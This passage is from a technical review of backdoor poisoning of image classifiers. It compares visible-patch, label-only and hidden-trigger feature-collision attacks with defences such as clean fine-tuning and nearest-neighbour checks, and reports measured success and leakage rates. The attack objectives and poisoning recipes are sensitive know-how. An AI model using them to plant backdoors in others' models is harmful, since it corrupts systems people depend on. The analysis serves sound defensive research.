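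The 25% fall in accuracy reported in the abstract applies only to the strengthened version of the attack. In this version, the attacker multiplies the weights and biases leading into the trigger neurons before publishing the American network, so that the sticker activates them more strongly. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered signs was 25.1 points below that of the unpoisoned network, compared with 8.6 points below without strengthening. Strengthening also reduced clean accuracy to 4.4 points below that of the unpoisoned network, which the victim might notice.

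The trigger caused only general confusion because, as in the toy model, clean images barely train the weights that lead out of the trigger neurons. Those weights should stay close to their random starting values, so the sticker pushes the class scores in arbitrary directions. Strengthening the trigger neurons makes the push bigger without directing it toward a particular class. Later attacks on published weights do direct the trigger toward a chosen class of the new task.

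Gu and colleagues also checked whether a victim could tell if someone had swapped the model they downloaded. In the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pre-trained networks, 20 of 27 model pages gave no checksum, a short code for confirming that a file is the original. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned this. A bug in Keras, a widely used software library, made its download function accept any checksum, even one that was all zeros.

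### How far inspecting the data helps

The method's main weakness is that anyone who inspects the poisoned images can see both the patch and the wrong label. This doesn't help the customer Gu and colleagues had in mind, who never sees those images, but it is a serious problem for an attacker who can only contribute data.

A fine-tuning set is often small enough to check by hand. At five seconds an image, one person could look through all 8,612 images of the American sign dataset in twelve hours. For larger sets, a quick filter can pick out the images to check first. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. Mislabelled images tend to get a high loss, and about 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned.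 A random 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

Deleting only the 20 would leave about 80 poisoned images, or 0.16% of the set. That might be enough to keep the backdoor working, since the single-target attack of Wang and colleagues mostly worked with about that share. But a person who has found the same odd pattern on 20 mislabelled images knows what to look for in the rest. Inspection is therefore a good defence against visible, mislabelled poison, if someone does it. Abbasi and colleagues describe automatic checks that serve the same purpose, such as comparing an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours.

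Adding the pattern only to correctly labeled images usually works poorly. Turner and colleagues put it only on images that already belonged to the target class. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the target classes they tried. A model can classify such images from their ordinary content, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern. Clean-label poisons get around this by also altering the rest of the image.

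### The same patch on newer models

The visible patch is still a standard test for new defences. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, used it as one of six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned the small adapter between the image encoder and the language model on 3,000 examples, some poisoned so that a patched image would produce a fixed phrase. They chose the poisoning rate to make the attack strong, so they did not test how little poison it needs.

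In *BadDet+* (2026), a closer successor to the stop-sign experiment, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues took detectors pre-trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned them on traffic signs, some of which carried a blue square and a false label. They then tested the detectors on new images with the square pasted in and on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger. The figures below are for plain data poisoning with the trigger in fixed positions.

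| Detector | Success, pasted trigger | True sign also detected | Success, physical trigger | True sign also detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3% | 34.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

The success rates with a pasted trigger are slightly higher than those from 2017, and the physical test uses more than the single photograph used then. The attack was many-to-one, so it provides no new evidence about the off-source rate.

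A detector can draw two boxes around one object, and Dunnett and colleagues count an attack as successful if either box has the target label. The columns for the true sign show that the poisoned Faster R-CNN still found it in 85.7% of cases with a pasted trigger and in nearly all cases with a physical one. A car with that detector would often receive both readings, and its response would depend on how the rest of its software resolved the conflict. Gu and colleagues used the same type of detector, but their reported success rates for stop signs do not measure how often it also detected the stop sign.

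## Fine-tuning on poisoned flower photographs: one source class against many

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared a backdoor aimed at one source class with a backdoor aimed at every class, which the BadNets experiments had not done. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, they took three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile) and fine-tuned all the weights on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and Flowers. Flowers contains 4,242 photographs in five classes, about as many images as someone adapting a downloaded model might have.

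To poison the data, Truong and colleagues replaced 10% of the target class's images with triggered images of the source class, labelled as the target. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this is 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. On Flowers it is roughly 80, or 2%. The target class stays the same size, so counting the images in each class would not reveal the poisoning. In the many-to-one version, the triggered images came from all the other classes.

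With ResNet-50 on Flowers, the reported success rate was 54% for the one-to-one attack and 72% for the many-to-one attack. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 58% and 97%. Clean accuracy was about the same as without poisoning.

Whether a backdoor is harder to plant with one source class than with many depends on which images the one-to-one score includes. At face value, it is harder with one, and much harder on CIFAR-10.

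### What the one-to-one score counts

Truong and colleagues describe their triggered test set as images of every class except the target. They do not describe a separate test set, limited to the source class, for the one-to-one attack. If they used the same test set for both attacks, the one-to-one score mixes attack success with leakage. With n equally large non-target classes, it would be

score = [S + (n − 1) · O] / n

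where S is the attack success rate and O is the off-source rate. A perfect one-to-one backdoor, with S at 100% and O at 0%, would then get a very low score, because most of the test images belong to classes that it should leave alone.

| Dataset | Reported one-to-one score | Score of a perfect one-to-one backdoor on the pooled test set | Lowest off-source rate that fits the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
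| Flowers | 54% | 25% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 11% | 53% |

The last column assumes that the trigger worked on every source image. If it worked on fewer, the off-source rate must have been higher than shown. If the test set also contained images from other classes, the reported scores are compatible with 100% success on the source class, and the gap between 58% and 97% means only that the one-to-one backdoor spread to other classes less than the many-to-one backdoor did. If the test set contained only source images, the one-to-one attack was weaker, and its off-source rate is unknown.

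The 54% and 58% scores seem more likely to be pooled over all classes. The leaky traffic-sign backdoor of Tang and colleagues worked on nearly every source image and scored 54.6% over all classes together. The datasets and networks differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it shows that a strong, leaky backdoor can score in the fifties when the classes are pooled.

The earlier toy model also fits the pooled reading better. Its first training step on a poisoned source image widens the gap between the target's and the source's trigger weights by about 1.95 times the learning rate. If half the poison comes from another class, the gap for each class widens by only about 1.47 times the learning rate. Concentrating the poison on one class should therefore flip that class sooner.

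*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) had already called this kind of leakage "collateral damage" and warned designers of defences not to assume any particular number of source classes.

*CASSOCK* (2022), a study of attacks that depend on the source class, does, however, provide some evidence that extra source classes strengthen an attack. It measured success and leakage separately on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, and both rose as the number of source classes grew. The suggested reason is that a network that sees the trigger on more kinds of image learns more about the trigger alone and less about the combination of trigger and class. However, part of the rise may come from a larger number of poisoned images.

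### Why clean source images make the trigger leak

In a many-to-one attack, the poisoned images all share only the trigger. In a one-to-one attack they also share the features of the source class, so a network could in principle learn the target label from the flower instead of the sticker. Correctly labeled images of the source class prevent this. Truong and colleagues needed at most about a tenth of a class for their poison, so most of the source images could stay in the training set with their correct labels.

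In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues tested how much these clean images matter. They trained a small network on correctly labelled handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The fine-tuning set also had 2,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The fine-tuned network classified almost every patched image of 0 to 4 as a 7, but only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

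Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 with their correct labels, and the rate on the untouched digits rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the amount of clean data did not cause the rise. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, the network can fit the poison partly by associating the shapes of those digits with the label 7. Clean examples rule that out, so the network has to rely on the patch, which looks the same on every digit.

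They explain the effect with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. One input feature stands for the content of the poisoned examples and another for the trigger. The model predicts that an input with the trigger but without that content will show this fraction of the planted behaviour:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty resists changes to the content weight and the trigger weight, respectively. In the digit experiment, L corresponds to the off-source rate. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%.

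The toy model didn't show this effect because it held the weights for each class's own features fixed, which amounts to assuming plenty of clean source images. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to recognize five kinds of flower will have clean images of all five. A one-to-one attack on such a model therefore faces conditions that favour leakage, and the attacker has little control over the clean images that other people contribute.

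The digit experiment had five source classes and a very simple network, so its percentages won't carry over to ResNet-50. But it did fine-tune a pre-trained model, and it measured leakage directly on unpoisoned classes.

### Changing only the labels

Poisoning only the labels gives the opposite ranking. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) consider an attacker who cannot alter any image, such as someone the victim pays to label photographs, so no training image carries the trigger. Their method, FLIP, changes the labels of selected clean images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on ordinary poison would.

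To find those images, the attacker trains a separate network on ordinary poison, with triggers and false labels, and saves its weights at many points during training. From a saved point, the attacker compares a training step on a batch that includes triggered images with a step on the clean originals, whose labels are adjustable and can at this stage mix several classes. An optimiser adjusts these labels until both steps end at nearly the same weights. The attacker then picks the images whose adjusted labels favour a wrong class over the right one by the largest margin, and changes only those images' labels.

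On CIFAR-10, Jha and colleagues compared a backdoor with one source class (trucks) to a backdoor with all nine non-target classes as sources. The target was deer, the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes, and the victim trained a ResNet-32 from scratch.

| Labels changed | Success, trucks only | Success, all nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 17.2% |
| 300 | 54.9% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 58.1% |
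| 1,000 | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 95.6% |

One source class was clearly easier than many, except in the smallest attack, which hardly worked either way. The score for trucks counts only triggered trucks, so it isn't ambiguous in the way the Flowers result is. The amount of leakage is unknown, because Jha and colleagues do not report how often the trigger turned other classes into deer in the trucks-only attack.

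A label-only attack could also succeed by teaching the network to classify trucks as deer with or without the striped trigger. Relabeling all 5,000 training trucks as deer had roughly this effect. The attack success rate reached 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0%, about what one would expect from a network that misclassifies one of its ten classes. FLIP with 500 labels lowered clean accuracy only from 92.4% to 91.7%. Even if all the additional errors were on trucks, they would affect only about 7% of trucks, so the high success rate must come mainly from the trigger.

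A simpler rule, which selects the images whose pixels correlate most with the trigger and changes their labels, gave the same ranking. With 5,000 changed labels, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of triggered trucks but only 30.8% of triggered images from all nine classes.

The ranking probably differs from Truong and colleagues' because the training data here does not contain the trigger. When mislabelled images have a visible sticker, the network learns the sticker itself, and this transfers to any image with a sticker. Without the trigger, the relabelled images have to substitute for triggered source images. That is easier for trucks alone than for nine dissimilar classes, which get only about 56 of the 500 labels each. Saha and colleagues report the same order for hidden-trigger poisons, which also contain no visible trigger, with 69.3% for a single source class and 30.7% for many.

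So a single source class is probably not harder to attack in itself. With visible triggers, the hard part is keeping the trigger from working on the other classes, and neither Truong and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues report a figure that shows whether their attacks did this.

Jha and colleagues also tested FLIP on a pre-trained vision transformer whose extractor the victim froze while training a new head. The attacker had chosen the labels with a small ResNet-32. The attack succeeded 14.5% of the time with 500 changed labels and 40.2% with 1,500, far below the 99.8% on a ResNet-32 trained from scratch. Some of that drop may come from the mismatch between the two networks, but a mismatch alone does not have to make the attack fail, because the same kind of labels reached 98.0% on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Much of the rest is probably because a frozen extractor cannot learn new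 features from the false labels.

FLIP has other limits. An attacker who knew only 20% of the training images and changed 500 labels had a success rate of 10.9%. SPECTRE, a defence that looks for statistical outliers among the features of the training data, cut the success rate of the full-knowledge attack from 87.2% to 0.2%.

### A second round of fine-tuning, on clean data

Truong and colleagues also tried to weaken their backdoors with several forms of regularisation, which are changes to training that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. These included logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores, and manifold mixup, which trains on blends of the features of different images. Regularisation usually lowered the backdoors' success rate, but some forms had no effect or raised it slightly.

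Fine-tuning the poisoned model again on clean images lowered the attack's success rate much more. For ResNet-50 on Flowers with a square trigger, the rate fell from 75% to 8%. Some of the remaining 8% may be ordinary mistakes, since a clean model also sometimes confuses flowers.

The toy model does not predict this, because clean images do not change its trigger weights and the backdoor should therefore persist indefinitely. A second round of fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor only if it changes the features that respond to the trigger, or if clean images contain some trace of the trigger's pattern.

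*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex. Such a loss has a single lowest point, which training approaches from any starting weights, so the effect of the poisoned starting weights fades. Larger learning rates speed up the removal. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and experimental results on them have varied widely.

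Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted several backdoors in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned the networks on clean data. Clean fine-tuning worked well against the BadNets patch when at least 10% of the original training set was poisoned, but failed at 5% and below. The table shows the results for the BadNets patch at the two lowest rates.

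| What the defender retrains on clean data | Success after 1% poison | Success after 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy after 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| The head only | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |
| The whole network | 99.8% | 99.1% | 92.1% |
| The whole network, starting with a random new head | 16.7% | 79.3% | 93.4% |
| The extractor only, under a random new head | 3.2% | 7.4% | 91.6% |
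| The whole network, with a penalty for resembling the old head | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 92.8% |

The result for the head alone matches the toy model's prediction. Min and colleagues explain the failures by plotting the features. With 10% poison, triggered images formed their own cluster, which a retrained head could separate from the target class. With 1%, they were mixed with the clean images of the target class, and ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network did not move them far enough. The method in the last row adds the term α⟨w, w_ori⟩ to the loss, where w is the new head and w_ori the poisoned one. This pushes the new head away from the poisoned one, so the extractor has to change its features to match.

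These percentages are shares of the whole training set. About 2% of the Flowers training set was poisoned, which is in the range where Min and colleagues saw clean fine-tuning fail. Truong and colleagues' backdoor was weaker to begin with, at 75% instead of 100%, which may partly explain why it vanished so easily.

Starting from a pre-trained network does not seem enough to explain it. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained Swin Transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned. After a variant of clean fine-tuning designed to find flatter regions of the loss, the BadNets patch still had a success rate of 98.4%. Replacing the head with a random one before fine-tuning the whole network cut this to 1.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

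The learning rate also affects how well fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a faint overlay. After 100 epochs, or passes through the clean data, the trigger still worked on 97.8% of images. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 could remove a backdoor within one epoch, but it also lowered clean accuracy. Alternating between high and low rates cut the overlay's success rate to 8.1% while keeping clean accuracy at about 94%. With only a tenth of the clean training data, the same schedule left the success rate at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate further reduced it, but also lowered accuracy by several points.

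*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) suggests why some backdoors survive fine-tuning on clean images. A backdoored model already classifies clean images well, so its clean loss is low and further training on them changes its weights little. In the paper's experiments, models stayed trapped in a "backdoor region" even when the defender used all the available clean samples. High learning rates and penalties for resembling the old head both force the weights to change more.

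A more recent audit, *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), shows that the measured success of clean fine-tuning against backdoors depends heavily on the test. It counted a backdoor as cleared if its success rate fell to 5% or less. Clean fine-tuning cleared the BadNets patch in all 11 runs on BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark, where 10% of the training data was poisoned. In the paper's own setup, with 5% poison and a small clean set, fine-tuning succeeded in one of eight runs. Against four other attacks on the benchmark, fine-tuning and two methods built on it succeeded in one of 69 cases. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that long clean fine-tuning of language models brought attack success close to zero but did not remove the backdoor completely.

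A backdoor's low success rate may rise again if the model is trained on more poisoned data. Sha and colleagues cleaned a model of the BadNets backdoor and then trained it on poisoned data again. The backdoor's success rate returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven to reach a similar rate. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise found that cleaned models relearned their backdoors within a few epochs from very few poisoned examples. A victim who keeps collecting images from the same places may therefore reintroduce the backdoor. Some attackers also design backdoors to survive clean fine-tuning, as in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

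Nearly all of this later evidence comes from many-to-one backdoors. In the toy model, a one-to-one backdoor needs a smaller push from the trigger, so a modest change in the weights might undo it. For real networks, this is only a guess.

Clean fine-tuning also requires images that the victim can trust. A victim who has such images, and who trusts the pre-trained model they downloaded, can discard the poisoned model and fine-tune the pre-trained one again on those images alone. The new model may be less accurate if there are few trusted images, but it will not have been trained on poisoned ones.

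## Hidden-trigger poisoning of a frozen AlexNet

Saha and colleagues designed poisoned images that look like ordinary photographs of the target class and have the target label, which makes them clean-label poisons. They lack the visible patch and wrong label that make BadNets poisons easy to spot. No training image shows the patch, which the attacker first reveals when presenting a triggered image to the finished model.

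Each experiment uses one source class and one target class, and the victim retrains only the last layer of a pre-trained network. These experiments are therefore the clearest published case of an attack on a chosen pair of classes through fine-tuning.

### Feature collision

The method adapts feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced for a different purpose. They wanted a model to misread one particular, unaltered test image, so their attack has no trigger. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from the class the model should report and looks for the poison x that minimises

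‖R(x) − R(v)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

R is the feature extractor and v is the test image the attacker wants misread. The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of v. The second keeps its pixels close to b, and β sets the balance between the two. (Shafahi and colleagues call v the "target" and b the "base", so their base class corresponds to the target class of a backdoor.)

Both terms can be small at once because an image has so many pixels. Slight changes to thousands of them add up to a large change in the features when all are chosen to push the same way. Shafahi and colleagues found that changing each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255 was enough on ImageNet photographs.

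Saha and colleagues replaced the single test image with triggered source images, and the soft penalty on pixel changes with a hard limit. For a target-class photograph t and a source image s′ with the patch pasted on, they look for the poison z that minimises

‖R(z) − R(s′)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The condition means that each pixel of z differs from the same pixel of t by less than ε, which was 16 out of 255 in the main experiments.

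Saha and colleagues optimise a batch of poisons together, because if they matched a single poison to a single triggered image, the head might generalise poorly to other images or patch positions. In every round they draw new source images, paste the patch at random positions, and pair each poison with a triggered image that has similar features. They then move the poison's features a small step toward that image's. Because the pairings keep changing, the poisons' features end up resembling those of triggered source images in general.

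### Why the boundary moves over images the head never saw

If a poisoned image has the same features as a triggered source image, training the head on it changes the head's weights exactly as if the triggered image had been used, mislabelled as the target. The attacker gets this effect with an image that looks normal and correctly labelled.

Real collisions are only approximate, but a short calculation shows how close is close enough. A two-class head reports the target whenever

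g(x) = w·R(x) + c

is positive, where w is the target's weights minus the source's and c is a constant. If the features of z and s′ are a distance d apart, then g(z) and g(s′) differ by at most ‖w‖d. Once training has pushed g(z) above ‖w‖d, the triggered image s′ must also fall on the target side. Shafahi and colleagues could stop optimising a poison when d fell below 3, which was the smallest distance between any two of their real training images.

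New triggered images have the same source-class content as the triggered images that the poisons match, and the patch shifts their features in the same way. The training set also contains correctly labelled source images, so the head has to put weight on this shift, and that weight then applies to the new triggered images too.

Shafahi and colleagues measured how far a single poison image moves the decision boundary. They froze Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, and retrained its head to tell dogs from fish, using 900 clean images of each and one poison. They repeated the attack for 1,099 different test images, and it succeeded every time. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The angle between the head's weights with and without the poison averaged 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened in the first epoch.

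That is a large rotation for one image out of 1,801. They attribute it to the head taking 2,048 features as input, more than the number of training images, which lets it fit every image, including the poison. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Saha and colleagues' two-class tests also had more features (4,096, the input to AlexNet's last layer) than training images (1,700).

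### Ten pairs of classes

Saha and colleagues drew ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, such as lighter and bee. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean target images and retrained only AlexNet's last layer. Averaged over the pairs, accuracy on triggered source images was 98.7% when the last layer was trained on clean data and 43.7% when it was trained with the poisoned images. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was 98.2%.

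With only two classes, 43.7% accuracy means an attack success rate of 56.3%, compared with 1.3% for the clean head. The patch clearly caused the errors, but it worked only slightly more often than it failed, whereas the attacks on handwritten digits in BadNets almost always succeeded.

More poisons or a bigger patch made the attack stronger.

| Poisons | Patch width in pixels | Accuracy on triggered source images |
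|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | about 61% |
| 100 | 30 | 43.7% |
| 200 | 30 | about 30% |
| 400 | 30 | about 21% |
| 100 | 15 | about 63% |
| 100 | 60 | about 12% |

Widening the patch from 30 to 60 pixels, which quadruples its area, helped the attacker more than quadrupling the number of poisons. But the larger patch covers about 7% of the image, so it is easier to notice when the attacker uses it, and some of the errors may occur because it hides the object. Adding poisons, in turn, gives a defender more examples to find.

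If every collision were perfect, hidden poisons would train the head identically to visible, mislabelled ones, so the gap between the two indicates how much the attacker loses by hiding the trigger. In Saha and colleagues' comparison on the same pairs, the results for the two kinds were within a few points of each other, so the attacker lost very little by hiding the trigger in this set-up.

Members of the same group followed up with *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024). They used the same ten pairs but froze seven newer networks and trained the head on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 600 poisons for each pair. VGG16 and the two ResNets are convolutional, like AlexNet. ViT-Base and CaiT are transformers, which split an image into small squares and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from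 them. PatchConv is a convolutional network with an attention layer at the end, and ResMLP has no attention.

| Frozen network | Success, visible mislabelled poisons | Success, hidden-trigger poisons |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 34.8% |
| ViT-Base | 69.6% | 61.4% |
| CaiT | 68.7% | 81.6% |
| PatchConv | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 23.2% |

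Hidden poisons did worse than visible ones on six of the seven networks, by 4 to 18 points. CaiT is the exception, but its two figures may not be comparable, because the one for visible poisons probably leaves out some pairs. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so an average over ten pairs has to be a multiple of 0.2%, but the unrounded figure for visible poisons is 68.67%.

The wider gap could come from the newer networks, whose features may be harder to match within the same pixel limit, or from the larger number of classes. A poison whose features get only part of the way to those of a triggered source image may still help move the boundary between two classes, but among a thousand classes it may lie nearer to an unrelated one. The two experiments differ in both the networks and the number of classes, so they can't separate these explanations.

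The hidden trigger's success also varies widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the follow-up, lists the results for each pair. Four of the ten pairs show the spread.

| Source and target | ViT-Base | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | PatchConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine to Australian terrier | 56% | 6% | 22% | 58% |
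| Hot dog to toy shop | 60% | 60% | 42% | 18% |
| Electric locomotive to tiger beetle | 84% | 28% | 48% | 80% |
| Can opener to cockatoo | 32% | 18% | 42% | 6% |
| Average of all ten pairs | 61.4% | 34.8% | 41.8% | 38.4% |

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the spread to how similar the source and target classes are, but similarity can only partly explain it, because the ranking changes from one network to another. Hot dog to toy shop was the easiest pair on ResNet-50 and the second hardest on PatchConv. Each figure comes from 50 test images, so differences of a few points mean little, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 6% and 56%. An attacker who needs one particular pair can't predict its success rate from the average and would have to test the attack on the extractor the victim uses.

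### Retraining more than the last layer

When Saha and colleagues retrained three layers of AlexNet instead of one, the attack became weaker. Accuracy on triggered source images was between 50.4% and 64.6%, compared with 43.7% when they retrained only the head. The attack success rate was therefore between about 35% and 50%.

The cause is probably the one Shafahi and colleagues found when they took a small AlexNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training all its layers with one poison in the data. Before this training, the poison and the chosen test image had almost the same features. Afterwards, the poison's features were back among those of the class it looks like, while the test image's features had stayed where they were and the decision boundary had hardly moved. Training had altered the early layers so that they no longer responded to the pixel changes that had brought the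 poison's features close to the test image's.

A collision depends on a quirk of one extractor. A frozen extractor keeps that quirk, so the head has to fit the poison's label by moving the boundary. Training that also updates the extractor can instead fit the label by removing the quirk. Retraining three layers allows some of this, but the earlier layers stay as the attacker knew them.

Seddik and Seddik found the opposite for visible poisons, which needed a weaker trigger when the features could adapt. The results are compatible because a visible poison contains the trigger, so a network that changes its features can become more sensitive to the patch, which appears again at test time. A hidden-trigger poison contains no patch and is linked to the triggered images only by the collision, which training can undo.

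Shafahi and colleagues made the link between each poison and the test image more durable by blending a faint copy of the test image into the poison, at 20% or 30% opacity, before optimising it. They also made the poisons from many different photographs, so that no simple change in the features would separate all of them from the test image. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The success rate for making it classify an airplane as a frog was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for those the network was least sure about before the attack. Leaving out the optimisation, the blending or the variety of photographs made the attack unreliable.

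Even when the attack worked, the boundary moved by less than a degree. Instead, the test image's features had moved to the other class. A hidden-trigger attacker could copy the blending step by adding a faint patch to the poisons, but that would give up some of the secrecy that is the method's main advantage.

### Twenty classes, a thousand classes and the missing off-source rate

The ten-pair tests don't measure selectivity, because each used only two classes. Saha and colleagues also trained a head on 20 classes, using 400 poisons. This test produced the success rates mentioned earlier, 69.3% for poisons that all imitated triggered images of one source class and 30.7% for an attack meant to work on images of any class. Both attacks worked, since the rate for a clean head that spreads its mistakes evenly would be well under 5%.

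Neither number is an off-source rate. The 69.3% was measured only on source images, and the 30.7% comes from a different attack, one meant to affect every class. The missing rate would have been easy to measure by pasting the patch onto test images from the other 18 classes and counting how many the single-source model assigned to the target.

The 30.7% may still give a rough upper limit for the single-source attack. In the earlier toy model, poisons from every class raise the target's trigger weight at least as much as poisons from a single class, and they also slightly lower the trigger weight of each non-target class. The trigger should therefore affect a given non-source class at least as much in the any-source attack as in the single-source one. If real features behave the same way, and the two attacks used equal numbers of poisons, the single-source attack had an average off-source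 rate of at most about 30%. This is a guess from a very simple model, and a rate within that limit could mean either a well-confined backdoor or a leaky one.

Leakage would not be surprising, because the training set contained many clean source images and no cover images, the conditions in which Clarke and colleagues saw the effect of a visible trigger spread to other digits. Hiding the trigger doesn't change this, because the head receives nearly the same features either way.

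With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the success rate was 36% with 400 poisons and 63.4% with 1,000. These poisons equal only about 0.03% and 0.08% of the roughly 1.28 million training images, but they are a large share of the target class. A typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so 1,000 poisons would make up over 40% of the enlarged class. The 600 poisons in the follow-up, which Subramanya and colleagues describe as 0.05% of the dataset, would make up nearly a third. Someone who collects images of a single class from one source could plausibly end up with that proportion of poisons, but an attacker who controls a random 0.05% of a large dataset could not produce it.

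Having a thousand classes also makes it possible to check whether the trigger sends images to the target class or just causes misclassification in general. With ViT-Base, Subramanya and colleagues found that 61.4% of triggered source images were classified as the target and 21.4% were still classified correctly, while the remaining 17.2% went to the other 998 classes. Without the trigger, the same network misclassified 22.6% of source images. The trigger therefore redirected images to the target class without increasing other errors. Clean models classified none of the triggered images as the target.

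This is good evidence that the backdoor has one target, but it doesn't show how many sources the backdoor has. The follow-up measured overall accuracy, accuracy on the source class and attack success. It did not report the off-source rate, which it could have measured on the 998 other classes.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which describes a later attack on face recognition and similar systems, measures the share of triggered images from non-source classes that the model assigns to the target. It calls this share the "suspicion rate", because a harmless user who happens to wear the trigger object could expose the backdoor. To lower the rate, the attacker adds "repel terms" to the loss used to make the poisons, which penalise the model for assigning triggered images of other classes to the target. Saha and colleagues' objective has no such term, so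 it does not control how the model classifies those images.

### What the attacker must know

The attacker computes every poison with R, so the basic method requires the victim's feature extractor. A poison that collides with a triggered image in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, noted that earlier clean-label attacks had worked only when the attacker had complete knowledge of the victim's model, and set out to make poisons that transfer to unknown models.

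When the victim freezes a standard public extractor, the attacker can download it. The attacker also needs example images of both classes, but not the victim's own training images.

Some later clean-label attacks need less information. *Narcissus* (2022) uses only representative images of the target class, but its trigger makes the model classify images of any class as the target. A one-to-one attack probably requires at least some knowledge of the source class, because without source images the attacker has no way to tie the trigger to that class.

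The choice of extractor affects how vulnerable the victim is. Subramanya and colleagues trained two versions of a small vision transformer on ImageNet, one with attention and one with simpler mixing layers in its place. The hidden trigger worked on 56.2% of source images in the version with attention and 37.4% in the version without it. The version without attention was also 5.5 points less accurate on clean images.

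*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) went further and trained the base network to resist poisons. The test used bullseye polytope, a stronger form of feature collision that surrounds the test image's features with those of several poisons. When the victim retrained the last layer on poisoned data with no added defense, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials on average. A supplier of pre-trained models could use this method to protect users who take no precautions, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 88.7%.

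### Finding poisons that look clean

Inspecting images by eye is a poor defence against this kind of poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the poisons of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image's features but keep its correct label.

However, a victim who has downloaded a public extractor can inspect the same features the attacker used. Saha and colleagues tried spectral signatures, a defence that removes the images in a class whose features deviate most along that class's main direction of variation. The defence did not reliably find their poisoned images.

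Deep k-NN uses the collision more directly, by flagging any image whose label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poison that has fully collided with a source image has the target label but source-class neighbours, so this check should catch it. Han and colleagues tested it against ordinary feature collision. The attack targeted one unaltered test image on a frozen ResNet-18, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They also tested their own method, SAGE.

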